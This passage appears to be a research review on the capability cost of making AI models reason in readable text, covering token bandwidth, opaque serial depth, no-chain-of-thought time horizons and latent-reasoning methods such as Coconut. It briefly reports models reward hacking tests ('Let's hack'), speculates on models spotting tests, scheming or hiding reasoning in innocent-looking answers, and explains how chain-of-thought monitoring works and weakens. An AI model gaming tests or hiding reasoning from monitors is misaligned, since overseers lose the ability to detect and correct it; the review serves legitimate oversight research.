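# The capability cost of making AI models reason in readable text

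## Text as the channel for a model's reasoning

A large language model generates text one word or piece of a word at a time. It computes which are likely to come next, adds one to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. Models do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps before answering, and researchers call these steps a chain of thought (CoT). *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng et al., 2025) describes how this practice began as a prompting technique and became the norm once developers rewarded models for correct answers, which encouraged the models to generate effective chains of thought on their own.

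A chain of thought is useful for checking what a model is doing because people can read it. But each written word holds far less information than the internal numbers that produced it. Many researchers therefore suspect that reasoning in text makes a model less accurate, slows it down or uses more computing power, and some have tried to make the channel carry more information or to bypass it. Others argue that a narrow channel can act as a regulariser, a constraint on training that limits what a model can fit and so may improve its results on new data. Both claims depend on how the channel works and what counts as a disadvantage.

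### One step, from the top layer to the input

A model's vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens, usually words or parts of words. Nearly all leading models use an architecture called the transformer, which turns each token into a list of numbers (its embedding) and passes that list through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes in information from earlier positions in the text, and then a second operation processes each position separately. The list of numbers at one position and one layer is called a hidden state. One run of the input through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it normally yields one token.

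Suppose a model is multiplying 17 by 24 and has so far written "17 × 20 = 340, and 17 × 4 =". The model processes the embedding of the last equals sign layer by layer, from bottom to top, and attention at each layer draws on the numbers written earlier. The top layer produces a single hidden state, which the model converts into a score for every token in the vocabulary. It then converts the scores into probabilities. A sampling step picks one token according to those probabilities, here most likely "68". The software looks up the embedding of "68" and feeds it into the bottom layer to start the next forward pass.

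Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, write this loop in two lines:

e(t) ← Decode(h(t−1))

h(t) = f(e(t); C)

Here h is the top-layer hidden state, e the embedding of the token sampled from it, f the whole stack of layers, and C the earlier context. Only e goes back to the bottom layer, so whatever else h represented is lost at sampling. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a paper on latent reasoning in chess, gives two examples of what might be lost: a spread over several plausible next steps, or a real ambiguity about which is right.

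The context C preserves a good deal of information from earlier steps. To avoid recomputing the whole text for every new token, the software stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each position at each layer. The key determines how strongly later positions attend to that position, and the value is what they take from it. These stored attention states make up the KV cache, which grows by one position with every token.

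### How many bits get through

Bandwidth here means the most information, in bits, that a channel can carry in one step. One token chosen from a vocabulary of 200,000 can convey at most log₂(200,000), or about 17.6 bits. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits, about 3,700 times as much. For a smaller model, Zhu and colleagues compare about 15 bits for a token with 40,960 bits for a hidden state of 2,560 numbers.

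These are upper limits, and both text and hidden states carry much less in practice. In *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026) give the limit for text as N·log₂|V| bits for a chain of N tokens from a vocabulary V. Text would reach that limit only if every token were equally likely at every step. Grammar and meaning make most words fairly predictable, so actual reasoning text carries much less. For hidden states, they replace the 16 bits stored per dimension with the smaller number that the model can reliably use, since the rest may be noise or accidental correlation. If that number were only 2, the hidden state in the example would still hold 8,192 bits, about 465 times the limit for a token. A large gap therefore probably remains after the correction, but the factor of 3,700 does not measure how much reasoning is lost.

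Giving a model a wider channel than text does not ensure that it learns to use it. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small, old language model, on school mathematics problems with hidden states in place of written steps, and the final answer was the only training signal. The model did no better than a version that answered without intermediate steps. The training signal was concentrated on the first hidden-state step and weakened over the later ones, so most of the added capacity went unused.

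Writing a token can also help the model in a way that bit counts don't measure. In the multiplication above, "68" is almost certain given the text before it, so it conveys almost no information in the technical sense. Writing it still helps because the product becomes input to the first layer, so every layer can use it.

The KV cache also carries information between positions. If keys and values are each as wide as the hidden state (many models store fewer numbers), a single position at a single layer adds 131,072 bits to the cache, and later tokens can use all of them. The transformer therefore has a wide channel from earlier positions to later ones, but only a narrow one from higher layers back to lower ones. As Wang and colleagues explain, a layer can draw only on what earlier positions computed at layers below it. In a 60-layer model, later positions can use a result from layer 40 in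 layers 41 to 60, but not in layers 1 to 40. Each further use of the result moves the computation to a higher layer, until no layers remain. The cache never holds the top layer's output.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that, in a standard transformer, any sufficiently long chain of serial steps has to pass through the written text at some point. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) set out to measure how long a chain can get before that happens.

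Each token carries little information, but the total grows with the length of the chain. A chain of 10,000 tokens can carry at most about 176,000 bits, more than two and a half times the size of the hidden state in the example. The two are equal at around 3,700 tokens. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) studies this trade-off in theory, using a mathematical model of a transformer that can move only a limited amount of information between parts of its input. With chain of thought, any problem that a computer can decide breaks up into a sequence of easy steps that each need only constant bandwidth, provided the model may write enough tokens. The number of tokens needed can be very large, and each one takes a forward pass.

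### Discrete, readable and short

The term "text bottleneck" conflates three properties of text as a channel for reasoning. Text is discrete, since each item comes from a finite list. It is readable, since the items are words used in more or less their ordinary senses. It also passes little at each step, only one token or at most a few, however long the whole text becomes. A method can drop one of these properties and keep the others, so if an experiment drops all three and performance improves, the result doesn't show which of them had been limiting it.

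*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) describes many designs that keep some of the three properties of a text channel (discrete, short and readable) but lose others. In one called abstract chain of thought, developers add tokens to the vocabulary that correspond to no words, so the channel stays discrete and short but is no longer readable. Token Assorted, described in the survey *Efficient Reasoning Models* (2025), mixes ordinary words with codes from a network that performs discretisation, which means replacing a continuous value with the nearest member of a finite set. Those codes are also discrete but unreadable. Coconut has none of the three properties, because the model feeds its top-layer hidden state straight back as the next input without ever picking a word.

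Text diffusion models draft many tokens at once and revise the draft over several passes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) compares Google's DiffusionGemma, run for 48 passes, with the matching ordinary Gemma model. It estimates the longest run of computation in each model that does not pass through readable text. DiffusionGemma's run is 28.6 times as long as Gemma's if what it hands from one pass to the next counts as unreadable, and 1.1 times as long if it counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues accept some text diffusion as readable under their definition, but suspect that it will be harder to follow in practice, because a model that produces a huge number of tokens in parallel may learn to express itself in ways that people cannot easily track.

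Something can also be readable without being discrete. One example is an image that a model draws as a step in its reasoning, because the pixel values can change by tiny amounts.

Those tiny shifts matter for training. Developers train a network by calculating how a slight change in each internal number would affect the error, then adjusting the weights to reduce it. The calculation runs backwards through the network and requires every operation to respond smoothly to small changes. Sampling does not, because a slight change in the scores either leaves the chosen token as it was or swaps it for a different one. Sheffield and colleagues point out that ordinary training therefore never carries the calculation back from one forward pass to the previous one through the token between them. The calculation can pass through hidden states that a model feeds back, so training can directly shape them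 to be useful in the next pass. Part of any advantage of continuous reasoning may come from this and not from the extra bits.

Readability is the hardest of the three to define, because a model that writes in English words may not use them with their usual meanings. Korbak and colleagues concede that a model could in principle use its tokens in senses that nobody can decode, but they argue that pretraining on human text leaves it with a strong tendency to use words roughly as people do. Sheffield and colleagues base their definition on the same idea and count a chain of thought as rooted in natural language even if later training garbles it. They want a standard that an outsider can apply before training begins, and they accept that some text that meets it will be hard to read.

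Limiting how much text each forward pass produces may not be enough to ensure shortness, because the model also has a cache. One pass could compute thousands of bits beyond its one token and store them there, and the next several thousand passes could read them out without doing any other work. Every pass would obey the limit, yet the system might behave exactly like one without a limit. Sheffield and colleagues suggest ways to rule this out, such as capping the bits passed relative to the total computation spent. They also mention, without endorsing it, a theoretical worry that a tighter limit could make the text less readable, because a model with very few tokens would be more likely to pack hidden information into each one.

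### What to hold equal

The capability cost of a constraint is the performance lost because of it, or the extra compute or data needed to maintain performance. Measuring this cost requires comparing two systems while holding something equal between them, and the choice of what to hold equal can change the result.

The simplest comparison gives both models the same training data, but one model may do more computation on that data than the other, so accuracy at equal training compute is a separate measure. For example, Wang and colleagues' latent feedback method, which returns the top-layer hidden state to the input, sometimes runs the same text through the model two or three times during training. In one of their mixtures, 75% of batches get a single pass, 22% get two and 3% get three, which averages 1.28 passes. A standard model trained on the same text does over a fifth less forward computation,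 and its developers could use the difference to train it on more text.

Once a model is in use, the relevant quantity is inference compute, the arithmetic used to produce an answer. Token counts are a poor substitute, because a model that writes half as many tokens but runs all its layers twice for each uses about the same compute. The comparison is easier when compute per token hardly changes. Wang and colleagues, for example, report that their feedback adds less than 1% to the compute of a forward pass.

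Latency, the time a user waits, depends on how much of the work has to happen in sequence. A text diffusion model can do more arithmetic than a model that generates one token at a time and still finish sooner if it fills in many tokens at once.

Wang and colleagues also test one trained model with the feedback on and off, so differences in data and training don't affect the comparison. However, a model trained partly for feedback may not be the best text-only model that the same budget could have produced.

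The regulariser argument is about generalisation, meaning higher accuracy on problems unlike those in the training data. Evidence that a model can cut its reasoning by half without losing accuracy gives the argument little support, because a model can reach the same accuracy with fewer tokens without learning anything new about the task. A constraint that improves generalisation may be worth having even if the model writes just as much as before.

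### Why developers put up with it

Models reason in text partly because it is convenient. A pretrained language model can already use written steps because it learned from text, but it needs special training to use hidden states as input because pretraining did not include them.

Safety researchers favor readable reasoning because it helps with oversight. Korbak and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organizations, argue that a readable chain of thought lets a person or a second system look for the intent to misbehave before or alongside the act. They expect that intent to show because a model has to use the text as working memory on hard enough tasks, so some of its reasoning must appear there, and because it often thinks out loud on easier tasks anyway. Models that exploit flaws in their tests have written things like "Let's hack"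 in their reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

The paper acknowledges that a chain of thought is an incomplete record, that a harmless-looking one proves little when the task did not require written reasoning, and that some dangerous acts need hardly any reasoning. The first of the two grounds also weakens as models can do more without it.

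Commercial pressure favors moving some reasoning out of text. In September, Fortune (2026) covered a report that OpenAI's Astra model used recurrent depth, in which a model runs some of its layers several times before it writes a token. This takes less computing power per prompt, but part of the reasoning never appears in words. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a 2023 model. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, interprets this as a claim that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning, and notes that Pachocki did not deny the use of recurrence. Two months later, Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, reported that better pretraining and some architectural changes improve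 what a model can do without written reasoning. They expect chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models grow more capable.

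## What models can do with and without written steps

Suppose a transformer is given a list of swaps, each between two of five cups, and asked for the final order of the cups. If it has to answer immediately, it gets one pass through its layers, whether the list contains ten swaps or ten thousand. If it can write down the order after each swap, each new token needs only a small calculation, and the number of steps can grow with the list.

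Forbidding the written steps is the most direct way to find out what they contribute. Theorists have done this for idealised transformers, where they can prove what is impossible without the steps, and other researchers have done it for commercial models.

### Proofs about fixed-depth transformers

Complexity theorists describe such limits with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each combine several values into one. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest chain of gates from an input to an output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so depth measures how many steps must happen in sequence. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays constant as the input length n grows and their size grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n⁵. These circuits may use majority gates,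 which check whether more than half of their inputs are 1.

A transformer with a fixed number of layers and no chain of thought can solve only problems in TC0. This assumes that the model stores its numbers with finite precision and that the width of its hidden state grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Li and colleagues show that if the model uses a constant number of bits for each number, it can solve only problems in AC0, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates. Those circuits cannot determine whether a long string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones.

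Written steps lift this limit. Li and colleagues prove that a transformer with constant depth and constant precision that writes T tokens before answering can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve. Roughly, each token can record the output of one gate, and the next forward pass reads the relevant tokens and computes another gate. The hidden state has to widen only in proportion to log n. Circuits of polynomial size can compute anything that an ordinary computer can in polynomial time, so a polynomial number of tokens is enough for all such problems.

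The problems a model can solve depend heavily on how much text it writes. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal find that a chain of written steps adds little if its length grows only with log n, where n is the length of the input. Under standard conjectures, a model with such a chain still cannot decide whether one point in a network can be reached from another by following one-way links. A chain that grows in proportion to n gives the model more power on inherently sequential problems. With polynomially many steps, the model can solve exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. They assume that numerical precision grows with log n, and their positive results also need a slightly generalised version of the normalisation step inside each layer.

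These theorems are about what some setting of the weights could compute, and training may never find that setting. They also concern inputs that grow without limit, whereas a model with 60 layers might solve every list of swaps that anyone gives it. Part of the argument also depends on an unproven conjecture, which most theorists believe, that no TC0 circuit can solve the cups problem for lists of every length.

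Experimental results are broadly consistent with this. Li and colleagues tested transformers on combining long sequences of reorderings (as with the cups), squaring a number repeatedly, and working out the output of a logic circuit. Letting the models use a chain of thought greatly raised accuracy, especially in models with few layers.

### Measuring the depth of a real model

The theorems treat depth as a constant without giving its value. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah propose a way to calculate it for a particular model. They treat everything the model does in response to a prompt, including all its forward passes, as one circuit, and mark the points where people can read the values, such as the prompt and the written tokens. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through the circuit that does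 not pass through a marked point.

Many circuits can compute the same function, so the definition uses the one with the smallest depth. It also limits the circuit's size, because a huge lookup table could reproduce any model at very low depth. Finding the minimum depth is probably intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the steps in the network's own arithmetic, which gives an upper bound on it.

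When each gate accepts at most two numbers, adding n numbers takes log₂ n rounds of pairwise addition, rounded up. By this count, a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output has a depth of 9. The first layer multiplies and applies a simple function to each result, which takes 2 steps. The second layer multiplies, adds four products in two rounds, and applies the function again, which takes 4 steps. The output takes 3 more steps, one for multiplication and two for addition. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the same method gives upper bounds on depth from 4,490 for the version with 1 billion parameters to 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters, but its upper bound is only about 2.6 times as high.

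Sheffield and colleagues, at Redwood Research, adapted this definition. In their version, a gate can be any function that turns two 32-bit values into one, and a circuit can have at most 10²⁶ gates. Text counts as readable if its tokens took their meanings from pretraining, unless developers have added outputs without such meanings or modified the model to treat the tokens as a code for some other kind of data. For a standard transformer, the resulting depth is roughly:

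depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the width of the hidden state, S is the number of tokens in the context, and the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms come from the long sums in each layer. Attention sums over up to S positions, and most of the other matrix multiplications sum d products. The formula assumes that attention covers the whole context, that each attention head works with about 128 numbers, and that the operation on each position expands the hidden state to four times its width. The last two assumptions contribute 7 and 2 to the constant of 17, and smaller operations contribute the other 8.

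A model with 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a context of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling its context would add 60 and doubling its width would add 240, but doubling the number of layers would double the depth to 9,840. Developers have made models much larger without adding layers at the same rate, so depth has grown slowly. Among open models that reason in text, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that.

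If the 60-layer model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, its opaque depth is still 4,920, because every token ends one path and starts another. The same is true if it summarises its own work in text or exchanges written messages with other models. If it instead takes 1,000 latent steps, feeding each hidden state into the next forward pass, a single path runs through all the steps and the depth rises to 4,920,000. That is almost 290 times the highest figure for an open model.

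Smaller changes to the architecture also matter. Recurrent layers pass a hidden state from each position to the next, so an opaque path can run through the whole text as well as through the layers. Sheffield and colleagues find that the open model Kimi-K3 has an unusually high depth for its number of layers because it uses a related kind of layer, which they consider somewhat concerning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also scores high, but they attribute this to their definition of depth, because the extra depth comes from a long series of operations that involve very little arithmetic.

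The DeepSeek case shows a wider problem with using depth to estimate a model's ability. Depth limits how many steps a model can take without writing them down, but two models with the same depth may differ greatly in how well training has taught them to use it. Researchers therefore have to test a model to find out what it can do without written steps.

### Time horizons without reasoning text

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, popularised measuring a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically need for tasks on which the model succeeds half the time. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their colleagues apply this measure to models that are not allowed to write any reasoning before they answer. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 benchmarks. The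 tasks include mathematics, coding, general knowledge, using software tools and hiding messages in text. The researchers used instructions and restrictions on the output format to keep the models from reasoning in writing first.

To estimate how long people need for each question, the researchers used existing records for some benchmarks and ran small trials for others. For the rest, they gave Claude Opus 4.7 examples of real human times and asked it for estimates. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to each model's success rate as tasks got longer, and found the task length at which the curve crossed 50%.

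GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes. Across all the models, the horizon doubled every 373 days (95% confidence interval: 167 to 691 days). The trend stayed roughly the same when Ward and colleagues used only questions with measured human times, or left out any single model. They think three minutes' worth of reasoning may be enough to decide whether to follow an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test, but probably not enough for complex long-term scheming.

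Their second measure rates each question by how much reasoning a model writes to answer it, instead of by how long a human takes. OpenAI's o3-mini, an earlier and smaller reasoning model, tried each question eight times, and the researchers recorded the fewest reasoning tokens it used in a successful attempt. Without writing any reasoning, GPT-5.5 answered half of the questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens. This figure, the token horizon, doubled every 437 days. A better model can evidently do internally much of what a weaker one has to write out, although o3-mini may also write more than it needs.

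Models have improved faster when allowed to write out their reasoning. METR's earlier study of software tasks found a doubling time of 182 days with chain of thought, about half that of the no-CoT trend. Ward and colleagues report that the two trends separate after GPT-4, and they attribute most of the progress since then to reasoning in text. The studies used different tasks, so the exact ratio may not mean much. But the gap fits what the theory would predict, since developers can let a model write ten times as much far more easily than they can give it ten times as many layers.

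Memorized answers could inflate the no-CoT results. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions test factual recall, but they argue that the overall figure still tracks reasoning, though imperfectly, because enough of the other questions require it. They also keep their datasets off the public internet to keep the questions out of training data. This protects future tests, but it doesn't show whether a model's training data already included the same questions from another source.

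These results could also underestimate what models can do without written steps. Answering instantly is unusual for a model trained to reason first, so better prompts might bring out more ability. A model could hide some of its reasoning inside an innocent-looking answer, which these tests would not detect.

### GPT-6 Astra

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (September 2026) reports results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 37 of the benchmarks. Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of them, with an average gain of 19.5 percentage points, but the gains varied widely between benchmarks.

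| Task, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder pattern puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 64% | 89% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 3% | 15% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

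Astra also answered every question correctly on a task that requires a chain of lookups, each depending on the last, even when the chain was ten lookups long. GPT-5.5 had scored 63%.

The time horizon was hard to calculate because Astra scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks and the suite has few tasks long enough to make it fail. A curve fitted to the real data gives 2.5 hours, with no meaningful upper limit. The researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with a confidence interval from 8 minutes to an hour. Adding only three imaginary benchmarks, at 4, 8 and 16 hours, would give 43 minutes. Adding none and leaving out the benchmarks that Astra had nearly mastered gives 9 minutes.

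The researchers estimate that the range is probably 15 to 40 minutes. They note that the UK AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes using mathematics alone. Ward and colleagues' trend, based on models up to April 2026, had implied only about 7 minutes by 2028.

In the comments, a reader asked what evidence there was for assuming that Astra would fail every long task, since the fitted curve did not predict this. One of the researchers replied that the curve isn't informative when a model has mastered most of the tasks, and that Astra still does badly on some puzzles that take people only minutes. It seems implausible that Astra could do a task that takes people 32 hours without writing anything down, but the size of the estimate depends heavily on how many failures the researchers assume.

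The appendix also gives a much lower figure for Astra, a median of two to three minutes across the 16 benchmarks that still gave a usable horizon of their own. That is about the same as GPT-5.5's overall result. The median leaves out the tasks on which Astra improved most, so it is probably too low. GPT-5.5's three minutes is also very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. Astra also ran with a different prompt, which told it to answer from immediate recall, and the researchers found that this prompt helped. Astra's improvement on particular tasks, such as ARC-AGI, is much clearer than any figure in minutes.

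In a further experiment, the researchers added filler tokens to the question in the form of numbers counting up from 1. Counting to 500 raised Astra's score in competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points, and counting to 1,000 gave no further improvement. The numbers contain no information about the problem, but each one gives every layer another position at which to compute. A model that only recalled memorised answers would be unlikely to improve this much, so the result is some evidence that Astra works out its answers to these problems.

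Filler tokens do not add serial depth, because nothing from the top layer feeds back to the bottom one. Part of the benefit of a chain of thought may therefore come from more room for parallel computation, whatever the words are. The benefit of filler varied by task. It made no difference on a few benchmarks that Astra had already mastered, and counting to just 10 lowered Astra's score by 14 points on a set of numerical questions about strategic scheming.

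### Better prediction, less need for text

OpenAI's November 2026 study looks for the causes of improvements in no-CoT performance (performance without a written chain of thought) from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to the business publication Inc. Russia. Pachocki and colleagues use no-CoT performance as one of two rough indicators of how hard a model will be to monitor. The other is controllability, the model's ability to change what it writes in its chain of thought. They find that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability. They link stronger no-CoT performance to better pretraining, which shows up as lower perplexity in the base model, the version before any further training.

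Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. OpenAI tracks its logarithm, which Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain as if choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and GPT-4 among 2.5. Many tokens are easy for any model to predict, so most of the improvement has to come from the difficult ones, where the gain is larger than this small average difference.

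Better prediction plausibly reduces the need for written steps because people often write down a conclusion without the work that led to it. A model in pretraining has to predict that conclusion anyway, so it benefits from learning to do the missing work within its layers.

In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) argues that a base model's perplexity correlates strongly with how well the model later performs without a chain of thought, and that all leading developers should publish how the two relate in their own models. Comparing companies would still be difficult because, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, perplexity depends on the training data and on how a developer divides text into tokens, and it doesn't capture anything that happens after pretraining.

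That omission matters, as OpenAI's own figures show. thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar perplexity, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models. This agrees with Ward and colleagues' finding that written reasoning produced most of the gains after GPT-4, but it is harder to reconcile with a no-CoT horizon that doubled every year throughout. Later training may also improve unwritten reasoning, or a single trend line through 14 models may hide a slow period followed by a jump.

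Astra's results don't separate the effects of pretraining and architecture either. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models, because it reportedly loops some of its layers, but they say the cause of its lower monitorability is unclear. Measuring the effect of depth would require two models that differ in depth but have the same pretraining data and compute, and OpenAI's public models include no such pair.

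Written reasoning can also make up for a model's smaller size. Inc. Russia describes earlier OpenAI research in which a fairly small model with a long chain of thought sometimes matched a stronger model that wrote little. The small model was easier to monitor but needed more compute to reach the same result.

All of these tests compare written reasoning with no written reasoning, so they measure how much a model gains from reasoning in text, but they cannot measure how much it loses because text is a narrow channel. The theory doesn't settle that question either. A model that writes a long enough chain of text can already solve every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and a wider channel would not let it solve more problems in polynomially many steps. A wider channel could only help by letting the model use fewer steps or learn to take them more easily. Testing that requires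 a model that passes something other than words between steps.

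## Reasoning in continuous vectors instead of words

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which feeds a model's top-layer hidden state directly back as its next input. Later work on latent reasoning usually starts from this method.

### How Coconut replaces written steps

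A Coconut model reads the question as ordinary text. A marker after the question then switches it to latent mode, in which it feeds its hidden states back in as input for a fixed number of steps. Each hidden state first passes through the model's final normalisation layer, which keeps its values from growing too large. A second marker switches the model back to text, and it writes the answer.

Since pretraining did not include such inputs, Hao and colleagues introduced them gradually. Suppose a training problem is to find how many eggs are left if a shop has 3 boxes of 12 and 5 eggs break. The written solution has two steps, "3 × 12 = 36" and "36 − 5 = 31". The model first trains on the full solution. In the second stage, two vectors replace the first step, and the model has to continue with "36 − 5 = 31" and the answer. In the third stage, four vectors replace both steps, and the model has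 to write only the answer.

Training corrects only the text that comes after the vectors, so the vectors just have to help the model predict that text. The first two don't have to represent 36, or anything else a person would write at that point. Hao and colleagues see this as an advantage because the model may find a better representation of a step than human language offers.

Reasoning in vectors makes training slower. When a model trains on written reasoning, all the correct tokens are known in advance, so it can process the whole solution in one forward pass. The model can't compute a vector until it has computed the one before it, so a chain of n vectors takes n + 1 passes, one after another.

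### Opposite results on arithmetic and logic

Hao and colleagues tested Coconut with GPT-2 on two kinds of problem. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics word problems. ProsQA, which they built, consists of made-up facts such as "every dax is a wug", and the model has to work out which of two conclusions follows by finding a chain of facts that leads to it.

| Training method (GPT-2) | GSM8K | ProsQA |
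|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Answer only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Coconut's stages, with blank "pause" tokens instead of vectors | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Coconut's stages, with nothing in place of the removed steps | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Vectors from the start, without the stages | 14.4% | 76.1% |

On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, Coconut scored twice as high as the model that answered immediately but almost 9 points lower than written reasoning. On ProsQA, it beat written reasoning by almost 20 points. It also took fewer steps than written reasoning on both, about 8 instead of 25 on GSM8K and 14 instead of 49 on ProsQA.

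A model that went through the same training stages without any vectors scored 95.5% on ProsQA. The vectors therefore hardly helped on this task, and most of Coconut's gain came from removing the written steps gradually. This makes the result weak evidence that text was holding the model back, and Hao and colleagues concede that computational capacity may not be the bottleneck on ProsQA. The vectors did help on GSM8K, where they added 10 points over pause tokens, although written reasoning still scored higher than Coconut.

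### Several branches in one vector

Hao and colleagues had another explanation for ProsQA. They suggested that a vector could hold several possible next steps at once, which researchers call superposition. To test this, they made the trained model switch back to text after one or two vectors and looked at the probability it gave each possible next concept. In one example, the most likely concept after the first vector had a probability of only 0.33. After the second vector, the model gave a probability of 0.87 to a concept on a different branch. If the model had written down its first choice, it would have been committed to it.

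*Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer can work this way. In the problem it uses, the model receives a list of one-way links between points, a starting point and two possible destinations, and must identify the only destination that can be reached from the start.

Take eight points, A to H, with links A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E, E→F and G→H. The model starts at A and must decide between F and H. Each point has its own embedding, written u with the point's name. After c steps, the vector in the proof is the sum of the embeddings of every point within c links of A, scaled to length 1:

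- step 0: u(A)
- step 1: (u(A) + u(B) + u(C)) / √3
- step 2: (u(A) + u(B) + u(C) + u(D) + u(E)) / √5
- step 3: (u(A) + u(B) + u(C) + u(D) + u(E) + u(F)) / √6

To answer, the model compares the final vector with the two candidates. F has a weight of 1/√6, or about 0.41, and H has zero, so the answer is F. A model that follows one path in text has to choose between B and C at the start. If it writes B, it reaches a dead end at D and has to go back.

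Two layers are enough for each step. The first copies each link's two ends to a single position in the text. The second has the current vector attend to the links whose starting points it already contains and add their end points. A final operation removes small stray values and makes the remaining weights equal.

This takes D steps, where D is the diameter of the graph, the largest number of links on a shortest route between any two connected points. Here D is 3. For constant-depth transformers that reason in text, the best result Zhu and colleagues know of uses a number of steps proportional to n², where n is the number of points. They haven't proved that text needs that many, and they list finding a lower limit as future work.

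The proof assumes that the embeddings are all at right angles, so the vector needs more dimensions as the vocabulary grows. It also assumes a maximum input length. Like the theorems about text, it shows only that suitable network parameters exist. The weight on each point also shrinks as the search widens. If every point led to ten new ones, three steps would reach 1,111 points, each with a weight of 0.03, and a real network would have to distinguish those weights from noise.

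Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, extend the argument to any calculation made up of operations that depend on each other. Suppose 1,023 operations form a tree, each combining two earlier results, with ten levels from the inputs to the final answer. A text model can do the operations one at a time, so its steps grow with the number of operations, while a latent model can do a whole level at once, so its steps grow with the number of levels. Again, the vectors have to be wide enough to hold all the results at one level.

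Assuming a standard conjecture about circuits, Xu and Sato prove that latent reasoning can do more than text in the same number of steps on problems whose depth grows only as a power of log n. Text can also solve these problems if the model writes enough of it, so the only advantage of latent reasoning here is that it takes fewer steps.

Xu and Sato used looped transformers in their experiments, which run the same layers repeatedly, because they found these easier to train than Coconut. On arithmetic expressions, four loops gave 99.4% accuracy, while 64 written steps gave 82.5%. On finding the least editing needed to turn one string into another, eight loops gave 90.7% and 64 written steps gave 94.8%. Each loop recomputes every position in the input, so it takes much more computation than a written step. Xu and Sato argue that the comparison is still fair for latency, because modern chips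 handle such parallel work efficiently.

### What text can do by drawing at random

Sampling discards most of what is in the hidden state, but it also gives the model a source of randomness, which Xu and Sato prove can be useful. One example is counting how many ways of setting a formula's variables to true or false make the formula true. Checking every setting soon becomes impractical, but for some kinds of formula a randomised algorithm can quickly get a good estimate. A text model can run such an algorithm because it draws a token at random at each step. The latent models in Xu and Sato's proof make no random choices until they produce output.

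Their theorem shows that if some counting problems have an efficient randomised approximation but no efficient deterministic one, text reasoning with polynomially many steps can approximate some counts that latent reasoning cannot. Under the same assumption, text reasoning can also draw fairly from some large sets of solutions when latent reasoning cannot. In an experiment on colouring the points of a graph so that neighbours differ, the text model's samples came close to covering all valid colourings evenly, while the looped model kept returning to a smaller group of them.

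This advantage comes from randomness, not from words themselves. The proof would not cover a latent model that added random noise to its vectors between steps.

### Later methods at equal model size

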